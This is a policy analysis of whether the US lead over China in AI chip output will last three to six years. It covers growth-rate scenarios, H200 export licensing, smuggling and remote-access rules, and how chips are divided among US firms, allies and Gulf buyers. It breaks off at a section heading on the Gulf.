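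By December 2026, enough had happened to check two years of McGuire's production figures, Blablová and Rahman's trend in memory bandwidth, and Futurum's claim about HBM3E. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50% self-sufficiency by 2027 looks too cautious, since counts by TrendForce and IDC suggest that China has already passed 50%. The forecasts for Huawei's compute, at 1% to 2% of Nvidia's, and for SMIC's 5nm yield come due next, in 2027. Ren's target and most of Futurum's dates follow in 2028.

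## Does the evidence support a three-to-six-year period of US dominance?

In 2029, three years from now, US-designed chips will very likely still provide several times as much new compute as Chinese ones. But there is little evidence that the US lead will end by 2032, the end of the six-year period. US-designed output has recently grown at least as fast as China's, and if that continues, China will not catch up.

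### A lag is not a countdown

The range of three to six years has no clear source. The closest match in wording is from June 2025, when the White House adviser David Sacks said China's AI models were perhaps "three to six months" behind, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. Tom's Hardware reported that he said Huawei's chip designs were at most two years behind.

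Other public statements about chips give longer periods. On 11 August 2025, President Trump praised Nvidia's Blackwell chips and said that others "probably won't" have them for five years. The National (2025) took "others" to mean Nvidia's competitors, some of which are American, while the Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), took it to mean other countries. By early November, Trump was calling Blackwell "10 years ahead of every other chip", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump says Nvidia’s new Blackwell AI chip will not be shared*. He gave no basis for either number.

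Specialists have given similar figures. SMIC was probably about five years behind TSMC in 2024, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024). In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says China won't make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia did. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

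The figures for SMIC and the H100 measure how far behind China is, not how long it will take to catch up. A five-year lag means that China can now do what the leaders did five years ago. ITIF quotes Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights as saying, in effect, that Chinese chipmakers had been two generations behind for a decade.

China's lag can also be measured in output. If US-designed output grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a 2% compute share produces as much as US designers did 4.3 years earlier (ln 50 ÷ ln 2.5). With a 4% share, the lag is 3.5 years. "Three to six years" therefore fairly describes how far behind China is, but if both countries' output grew at the same rate, the lag would be just as long in 2040.

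The forecast also depends on its starting date. Three to six years from 2026 is 2029 to 2032. Counted from the first broad chip controls in October 2022, the range is 2025 to 2028, and the earlier date has already passed without China coming close to ending US dominance. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar complaint about forecasts of powerful AI, pointing out that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic expected it in 2026 or 2027 and that the company's later paper moved the date to 2028. That paper, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but this lead is in the capability of AI models, not in chips.

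### How fast China would have to grow

The time China needs to reach a given compute share depends on its present share and on how fast each country's output grows:

years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(Chinese growth factor ÷ US growth factor)

A growth factor is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The table applies the formula to a Chinese share of 2% in 2026. The results are this report's own calculations, not a published forecast.

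| Chinese output grows | US-designed output grows | Years to 10% | Years to 25% | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 2x a year | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 3x a year | 2x a year | 4.0 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| 4x a year | 2.5x a year | 3.4 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| 3x a year | 2.5x a year | 8.8 | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 2x a year | 2.5x a year | Never | Never | Never |

China owns roughly 10% of the world's AI compute today, so output at the 10% target might let it keep its position without imports. At 25%, it could keep 10% for itself and have 15% left to export. IFP assumes that buyers outside the United States take a quarter of the American chips that don't go to China, and China's exports could replace more than half of those chips.

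China's starting share could be as high as 4%. The production figures that IFP uses for 2026 imply 2.4%. Epoch AI's newer figures imply about 4%, with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for China, if Huawei's rivals add a third to its total, and roughly 30 million for the United States. Starting from 4% instead of 2% would shorten every figure in the first row by a year and every figure in the second row by 1.7 years.

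The growth rates matter more, and so far they don't favour China. Epoch AI estimates that newly sold AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, while IFP expected US-designed output to grow 1.9-fold in 2026, from 3.67 million B300-equivalents. Huawei's compute rose about 1.6-fold, from about 550,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, based on SemiAnalysis's count of each chip, to 880,000 in 2026, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce expects shipments by all Chinese designers to grow a little over 1.8-fold. Even on the figures most favourable to China, 1.8-fold growth against 1.9-fold for US designs, its share shrinks slightly.

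China's AI chip output could grow faster once its new factories open. Suppose China reached its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month by the start of 2028, used all of them for AI chips, and got a 50% yield. With 80 dies per wafer and two per chip, it would make 24 million chips like the 910C that year, or about 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 15 times its 2026 output, which means output would grow nearly fourfold a year for two years. If China also met its 2030 target of about 600,000 wafers a month and ran those factories for the whole of 2030, output would grow about threefold a year on average from 2026 to 2030.

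The three-to-six-year range therefore roughly assumes that China meets its factory targets, stops making advanced phone chips, and gets enough memory. The 24 million chips would need about 190 million stacks of HBM, nearly a hundred times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. Better designs could get more computing power from each wafer, but the range also assumes that growth in US-designed output slows a little, to about twofold.

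One or two years of very fast growth would prove little, because China is starting from such a low level. IFP expected the American advantage in HBM production to fall from 3,090-fold in 2025 to 70-fold in 2026, which would still have left China very short of memory. Reaching parity through 5.6 years of fourfold annual growth would mean multiplying output by about 2,500.

Fourfold annual growth in Chinese output also would not necessarily help a Chinese lab train larger models than its American rivals. CFR reports that the compute needed for a frontier training run has risen 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continued, each year's Chinese output would support slightly fewer frontier runs than the previous year's.

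China's fastest growth may come after 2030, when it could have more of its own machines. Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that China would greatly expand chip production over the next five to ten years. He is sure that it will make DUV machines without foreign parts by 2030, and guesses that it could build about 100 that year, a number he calls "a shot in the dark". At 1,500 wafers a month each, the rate in the earlier illustration, 100 machines could support another 150,000 wafers a month. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. His forecast is more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's forecast for machines that can make 7nm chips.

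### Yearly output and installed stock

AI companies also use chips they bought in earlier years, so China could overtake the United States in yearly output and still have less total compute. The next table uses the most favourable growth rates for China, with Chinese output growing fourfold a year and US-designed output twofold, and sets US-designed output in 2026 at 100 units. Each side's stock is everything it has made since the start of 2026, assuming no imports and no retired chips.

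| Year | US-designed output | Chinese output | Chinese output ÷ US | Chinese stock ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 400 | 32 | 8% | 6% |
| 2030 | 1,600 | 512 | 32% | 22% |
| 2032 | 6,400 | 8,192 | 128% | 86% |
| 2033 | 12,800 | 32,768 | 256% | 171% |

The American lead in stock lasts only a year longer than the lead in output, because output is growing so fast that most of the stock is new. With slower growth, the delay would be longer. If US-designed output stayed at 100 units and Chinese output doubled every year, China would still overtake the US in output in 2032, but not in stock until 2034.

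China imports AI chips, so the US lead in computing power owned is currently much smaller than its lead in chip output. US-designed output is 25 to 50 times China's, but Epoch AI estimates that the United States owns 72% of computing power and China 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. The gap is smaller still when chips are counted regardless of their power. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, including 2.7 million that were versions American companies made for the Chinese market.

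If imports stay low, China's share of the world's installed compute will probably fall before it rises. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China's share of advanced AI chips at about 15% in 2024 and forecast little change. Epoch AI's estimate is 10%, so the decline may have begun, although the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

New chips soon provide most of the computing power in use, even if the old ones still work. When sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales are only 40% of the next year's. Chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of the stock's computing power, so scrapping them would hardly matter. If sales were flat and chips lasted five years, they would make up 40%.

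Old chips also lose value because they take up electricity and space that newer ones would use better. If every chip in the table lost a quarter of its usefulness each year, China's stock in 2032 would be 99% of the American stock instead of 86%. Shortages slow this loss because companies that can't get new chips keep the old ones running. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in May that American companies faced a chip shortage. Old Nvidia chips should keep their value longest in China, where the alternatives are worse.

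### What could end the lead sooner or prolong it

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would cut the US lead in output fastest, because TSMC still makes most US-designed chips there. If 90% of US-designed output stopped, China's compute share would rise from 2–4% to 20–40% even if China made no more chips than before. TSMC's factories in Arizona could replace only part of the loss at first.

The lead in stock would last much longer. Suppose the world's AI compute is 100 units, of which the United States owns 72 and China 10. At recent growth rates, about 60 of the 100 units are less than a year old, so China's own output is around 2 units a year. If US-designed output stopped completely and Chinese output doubled every year, China would own 14 units after one year and 70 after four, and would catch up slightly later, even without imports. Failures among American chips would shorten that time,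 but a war could also cut China off from the foreign parts its factories need, making it very difficult to double output.

A memory breakthrough would have a limited effect, because China would soon run out of wafers. If it used all of its current 20,000 or so advanced wafers a month for AI chips at a 30% yield, it could make about 2.9 million 910C-class chips a year. These would be equivalent to 2.2 million H100s, or around 7% of US-designed output, up from 4% today. That increase would save China about a year at the growth rates in the first row of the catch-up table.

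The breakthrough would also have to extend to making HBM, or to designing chips that need less of it. Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would slow the chips too much, because a processor has limited space along its edges for memory connections. Patel calculates that one stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 mm of edge. The DDR5 memory used in ordinary computers delivers 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second through the same space, about 20 to 40 times less.

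Electricity could limit how many chips American companies can use. According to *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026), about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity will come online in the United States this year, on top of the existing 75 gigawatts. The country's likely share of 2026 output, about 9 million B300-equivalents, would need 18 gigawatts if each chip and its share of the server used 2 kilowatts. That leaves little to spare, especially as some of the new capacity will go to other uses. But a power shortage would reduce the output of US-designed chips only if customers cancelled their orders. Otherwise, the chips would wait in warehouses or go to countries with spare electricity. Patel thinks the long-term limit is chipmaking capacity, especially the supply of EUV machines, and that limit would slow the output of US-designed chips directly.

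China, by contrast, has spare electricity but too few chips. Futurum quotes Jensen Huang as saying that China has fully powered data centres standing empty. More electricity would therefore add little computing power until China has more chips.

A long fall in American spending is the most plausible way for the three-to-six-year range to come true. Suppose US-designed output stopped growing and Chinese output doubled every year, which is only slightly faster than its recent growth. China would then reach a 10% share in 2.3 years and parity in 5.6, because the ratio of growth rates would match the first row of the catch-up table. A small cut in spending wouldn't be enough, because other customers would buy the freed-up chips while supply is scarce.

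Patel estimates that companies are investing nearly a trillion dollars in American data centres this year. If the returns disappoint and AI develops slowly, he thinks China could eventually overtake the United States in chip production. If the returns are good, they will pay for more chips and prolong the lead. In March he expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have ten gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about two at the end of 2025, so its gigawatts would have to grow 2.2-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster still as chips improve. When his interviewer asked whether China would overtake the United States by 2035, Patel said the uncertainty was too large for an estimate.

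## Would selling chips to China shorten or lengthen the lead?

Large sales of American chips would shorten the US lead in computing power at first, because China would receive the chips years before the sales could have much effect on its own factories. The sales would lengthen the lead later only if they slowed Chinese chipmaking considerably, and there is little evidence that they would. Few of these sales have happened so far. Beijing has kept out most of the chips that Washington approved, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

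### Four ways to get compute from abroad

Chinese companies can get computing power from abroad by importing American chips legally, smuggling them, having foreign factories make Chinese-designed chips, or renting chips in foreign data centres.

Smuggling is easier to see in prices than in quantities. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while Nvidia's official price for Chinese buyers was reportedly about $27,000. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. In December, Jensen Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had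 ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

The best-known case of foreign fabrication is the batch of dies TSMC made for Huawei's proxy. Chinese designers can also order from TSMC openly if their chips stay below the US limits. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip exceeds those limits unless it has grounds to treat the chip as uncontrolled. A US rule issued in November 2026 left foundries with fewer such grounds, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

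The same rule deals mainly with renting. Since October 2023, the US has required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but that requirement did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that it did not regulate providing computing capacity as a service, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

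The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure McGuire used in his production model. National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s or 223 B300s would exceed that limit. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

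Two weaknesses remain. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips there. BIS's earlier support for a bill to give it authority over remote access could help anyone who challenges the rule, because it suggests BIS thought it lacked that authority.

Renting was probably worth more to China than legal imports. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of the lost revenue would presumably be from Southeast Asian data centres with few Chinese customers. But Nvidia's licensed data-centre sales to China were only $2.4 billion in their best recent quarter, or less than $10 billion a year at that rate.

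### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened version of the H200, to comply with the export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US began requiring licences for the H20. It agreed to grant them in July, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies there from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, making it the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for China.

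BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exporters could send China no more than half the quantity they shipped to US customers, and the exports could not take factory capacity away from American buyers. The chips also had to pass through the US for independent testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them there.

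Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they received. They had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made about 250,000 more by early March, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. Washington wanted the sales to go ahead. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

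That month, Chinese officials were reportedly telling companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

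### What has reached China

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters (via CNA). One person said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If there were five such companies, the mainland had about 50,000 H200s from official sales, plus an unknown number from intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest a small total. At $27,000 per chip, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October would amount to at most 89,000 H200s. The chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue for most of them, or the stockpile was smaller than Reuters' sources believed. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, because Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's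 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had left the week before and was back in charge by early December.

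Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero is therefore roughly accurate for advanced data-centre chips, but Nvidia still has Chinese customers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker workstation card that Nvidia can sell legally, at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. IDC's surprisingly high count of Nvidia chips in China may include cards like these.

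As of early December 2026, Washington still reviews H200 exports case by case and does not allow Blackwell sales to Chinese buyers. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach bills to the defence act, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-level chips for at least another 18 months. Trump has suggested selling Blackwells to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Such a ban could have expired by then.

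### How much compute the sales could add

The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The table compares several sales volumes with China's own output in 2026, which is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents based on Epoch AI's figures.

| H200s | Basis | Addition to Chinese output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Five companies with 10,000 each | 4% |
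| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 50% |
| 1 million | IFP's upper estimate of what the January rule allows | 83% |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 250% |

McGuire's scenario has Nvidia selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He concludes that China would acquire more compute in 2026 than it could make on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029. Newer production figures support his dates. Imports and domestic output would total 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Domestic output alone would reach 3.9 million in 2028 and 7 million in 2029 if it grew 1.8-fold a year. But McGuire wrote before the January rule, which turned out to allow at most a third of the 3 million chips he assumed for 2026.

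IFP estimates that the rule allows between 787,000 and 1 million chips, and that 1 million would be about four times what China could make in 2026. That ratio now looks much too high, because it implies Chinese output of only about 250,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei alone. A million H200s would still nearly double China's new compute for the year.

An estimate credited to The Substrate puts China's 2026 imports at up to about 230,000 B300-equivalents and its domestic output at about 40,000 (range 25,000 to 200,000). The import figure seems to be the legal maximum, not a forecast, because 230,000 B300s equal about 785,000 H200s by TPP, almost exactly IFP's lower estimate of what the rule allows. The domestic figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei equals about 350,000 B300s on the 8-bit measure.

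National totals can understate what a limited number of H200s would do for Chinese AI. An H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, three times as fast as Huawei's best-selling 950PR, and it comes with high-bandwidth memory that the US does not let China buy separately. A million H200s would contain 6 million stacks of this memory, three times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. China could also gather the chips in one place. McGuire estimates that the largest data centre in operation in December 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the computing power of about 275,000 H200s. If Beijing had given all of the reported 200,000 or so chips to a single laboratory, it would have had almost three-quarters as much.

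### Whether American buyers would lose chips

The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce supply for American customers. In assessing whether they would, IFP distinguishes between chips Nvidia already has and chips it would have to make.

The evidence is mixed on whether selling existing chips to China would deprive American buyers. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. But American companies still wanted the computing power, and the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour in 2025. Some of these companies might have bought H200s at the price China was offered, which was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers were asking. IFP finds only weak public evidence that American buyers would lose out, and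 recommends that BIS ask companies for their private order and price data.

IFP's case is much stronger for newly made chips. Every leading American AI chip competes with the H200 for wafers, memory or packaging, and all three were scarce in 2026. TSMC said demand for its 3nm wafers was three times its capacity. The H200 uses an older 4nm process, but each TSMC process shares 85% to 90% of its tools with the next, and TSMC is converting some of its older lines to 3nm. Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for memory.

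The trade-off is clearest in memory. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM3E, and Nvidia's B200 needs eight of the same stacks. The memory in 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s, which have as much computing power as 171,000 H200s. For each unit of computing power China gained, American buyers would lose 1.7 units.

That calculation assumes memory makers can't increase their output in time, and that Americans would get the B200s. The second assumption is reasonable, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Nvidia's behaviour also supports it. When H200 sales stalled in March, the company moved production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers. In November, Kress said the rule on remote access would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

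American buyers would lose more compute than China gained, but China's gain would shorten the lead more than their loss would. If Nvidia made a million new H200s for China, other buyers would lose 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 6% of the roughly 30 million that US designers are producing in 2026. China's new compute would rise from 1.2 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or from 4% to almost 8% of what everyone else received from US designers. Even if other buyers lost nothing, China's figure would be over 7%. To double its share through domestic production, China would need a year if its output grew twice as fast as American output, and 1.7 years if it grew 1.5 times as fast.

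### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that keeping China dependent on American technology is worth a smaller lead now. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese programmers writing for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and every program they write for it makes switching harder. Without Nvidia chips, they would have to use Huawei's CANN. They would find its faults and help fix them, which would make switching easier for the next company. Chinese laboratories might then release models that run best on Huawei's chips, giving foreign customers a reason to buy those chips too.

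Sales would also take money from Huawei. A million H200s at $27,000 each would cost $27 billion, more than twice the $12 billion that Huawei expects from AI processors in 2026. Chinese companies have limited budgets, so large purchases from Nvidia could leave Huawei with less to invest and fewer big customers to test its products. Nvidia could spend its profit on research, and the US government would collect up to $6.8 billion in tariffs. If China relied on American chips, Washington could cut off the supply in a crisis. American companies would still have better chips, because the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips.

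The claim about research funding is the weakest part of this case in 2026. Huang has forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027, and selling a million H200s would add less than 3% to that. If Nvidia made the H200s with memory it could have used for B200s, it might earn nothing extra. Revenue from China would matter more if demand elsewhere fell. Before the controls, Nvidia got 20% to 25% of its revenue from China.

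Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips even for the Chinese market, so modest sales of Nvidia's H200s would mostly go to buyers it could not have supplied, though they might force Huawei to charge less. Nvidia could leave Huawei with unsold chips only by selling China so many that the US lead in compute shrank substantially.

The software argument is more persuasive, but it depends on Beijing letting developers use Nvidia's chips freely. Beijing is reportedly reserving H200s for training and steering inference to Chinese processors. That would give it American chips for the work that Chinese ones do worst and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. IFP cites a forecast that inference will account for up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, so CANN would still get a lot of use. But Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips after four years of controls. They ordered the RTX PRO 5500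 mainly for inference, which Beijing wants them to run on domestic chips.

### Does selling slow Chinese chipmaking?

For sales to lengthen the lead, Chinese companies or the state would have to invest less in chipmaking when American chips are available. The record so far suggests they don't. Huawei's network greatly increased its spending on chipmaking equipment between 2022 and 2024, while Nvidia was legally selling China weaker versions of its chips. In February 2026, a month after the US opened the way for H200 sales to China, Nikkei reported that China planned to greatly increase its output of advanced wafers.

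This evidence is not conclusive. The 2022 controls may have convinced Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers, in which case later sales would have come too late to change its plans. China might have invested less if the US had never restricted chips. But the Chinese state was funding lithography companies two decades before those controls, and a return to unrestricted sales would not remove China's fear of being cut off again.

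Export controls on American chips do push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, as critics say. The Indian Express reports that Huawei has gained market share, and an Nvidia spokesperson says that Chinese makers of workstation chips have seen "unprecedented growth since 2022". But a larger market share does not mean that SMIC can make more wafers or CXMT more memory. The chip controls can increase Chinese output only gradually, as higher prices and secure orders pay for new factories. Much of the pressure on China to develop its own chipmaking machines comes from separate controls on that equipment, which would remain even if Nvidia could sell freely.

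To illustrate how large the effect on investment would have to be, suppose the US sold China a million H200s every year from 2026, and that this slowed the growth of Chinese chip output from 1.8-fold to 1.6-fold a year. The table gives the total compute China would have acquired since the start of 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| By the end of | Without sales | With sales and slower Chinese growth |
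|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2027 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 2028 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 2029 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| 2030 | 26.8 | 24.0 |

China would have more compute with the sales than without them until 2030, even though its own output that year would be 38% lower. If the sales slowed growth only to 1.7-fold, this advantage would last until 2031, and if they had no effect on growth, it would never end.

The United States would gain most if it sold chips long enough to weaken Chinese chipmakers and then stopped. Beijing has good reason to expect this strategy, and its import limits protect Huawei against it. China admits a small number of H200s for training, which gives it some of the compute without giving up much of the market that pays for its own chip factories.

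## How should American chips be divided among US firms, allies and the Gulf?

The United States can be selective about chip exports to large foreign buyers for several years, because China cannot yet offer them an equivalent supply. The Gulf sales announced so far would take less than a tenth of one year's American output, and American companies would use many of those chips. Small buyers have more choice, since Huawei could already spare a few thousand chips for a country that Beijing wanted to win over.

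### Why there are too few chips

In 2024 and 2025, electricity for data centres was the main limit on new AI computing capacity, but in 2026 chip supply became the tighter limit, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC and the big memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as spending on AI took off. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. Memory companies remembered earlier slumps, which had cut their industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

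Manufacturers can't fix the shortage quickly, because an advanced factory takes two to four years to build. By May 2026 TSMC had sold its 2nm capacity through 2028, along with the output of an Arizona factory it had not started building. It had reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected supply to meet demand in 2027 at the earliest, while the head of SK Hynix thought memory chips could remain scarce until 2030.

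Until then, a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to another. Sellers allocate chips mostly through prices and long-term contracts, which favours the largest American companies and puts university researchers at a disadvantage. Congress gave $30 million in 2026 to the National AI Research Resource, which provides these researchers with computing power. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding.

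CNAS would withhold chips from China but export them "aggressively" to allies. These policies are more compatible than they sound, because most American chip exports go to data centres that American companies are building abroad. The shortage those companies complain of already includes the chips they want for foreign sites. If Washington made them build only at home, they might again lack the electricity to run all their chips.

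Who uses a chip therefore matters more than where it is. A chip in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI uses still adds to American computing power, although it is more exposed to theft, military attack and pressure from the host government. A chip that an Emirati company uses to serve its own customers is a loss to American buyers.

### From country caps to named companies

The Biden administration tried to divide the supply by country. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, put the United States and 18 close allies in a top tier that could buy almost freely. Most of the world, including the Gulf states, was in a second tier, with a basic limit of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. Governments that signed agreements with Washington and companies that met security standards could get more. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries were in a third tier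 that could get almost none.

Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally rescinded most of it 18 months later, in November 2026, including its controls on exporting the trained parameters of AI models.

The administration replaced the caps with individual deals. In May 2025 it agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). If all those chips were B300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the UAE would get 25 times as much computing power in one year as the framework's basic limit had allowed it in three. The Saudi deals of the same month involved over $80 billion of investment in both directions.

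Deliveries started on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42, the UAE's main AI company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

Since 10 July 2026, a US rule has let the Emirati government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence and in any quantity (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Other companies there still need licences but can ask to join the exempt list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. G42 and Core42 will lose their exempt status on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it.

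The change rewarded the UAE for fighting alongside the United States against Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Critics also alleged a conflict of interest, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, and other investors had put $500 million into a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of that stake. The White House denies any conflict, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family.

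Washington next approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, on 23 November 2026, according to Wilkins in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*. Soon afterwards, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

For most close allies, including Japan, South Korea and much of Europe, BIS does not require a licence unless the chips are for a restricted user or purpose. Before November it required licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule on remote access added five more, including Malaysia and Brazil. Shipments there to American companies are exempt, but someone must report them to BIS every month. (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts that duty on the recipient and Morrison Foerster puts it on the exporter.)

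### Other attempts to set priorities

In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of American companies that offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, software and AI models. CNAS backs the programme but points out that it depends on having chips to export.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it in its version of the 2025 defence act, but negotiators removed it that December. The measure was aimed mainly at China, so it would have done little to settle competition for chips between American companies and the Gulf.

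The January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) already gives American buyers some priority over Chinese ones by protecting the American share of foundry capacity. The UAE rule has no equivalent test. BIS says only that Emirati access will not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States.

A draft rule in 2026 would have made large exports depend on security promises and investment in the United States. The November rule has no such general requirement and controls chips by destination and user. Washington still negotiates investment country by country, and the UAE, for example, has promised to invest $1.4 trillion.

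### How much the Gulf would take

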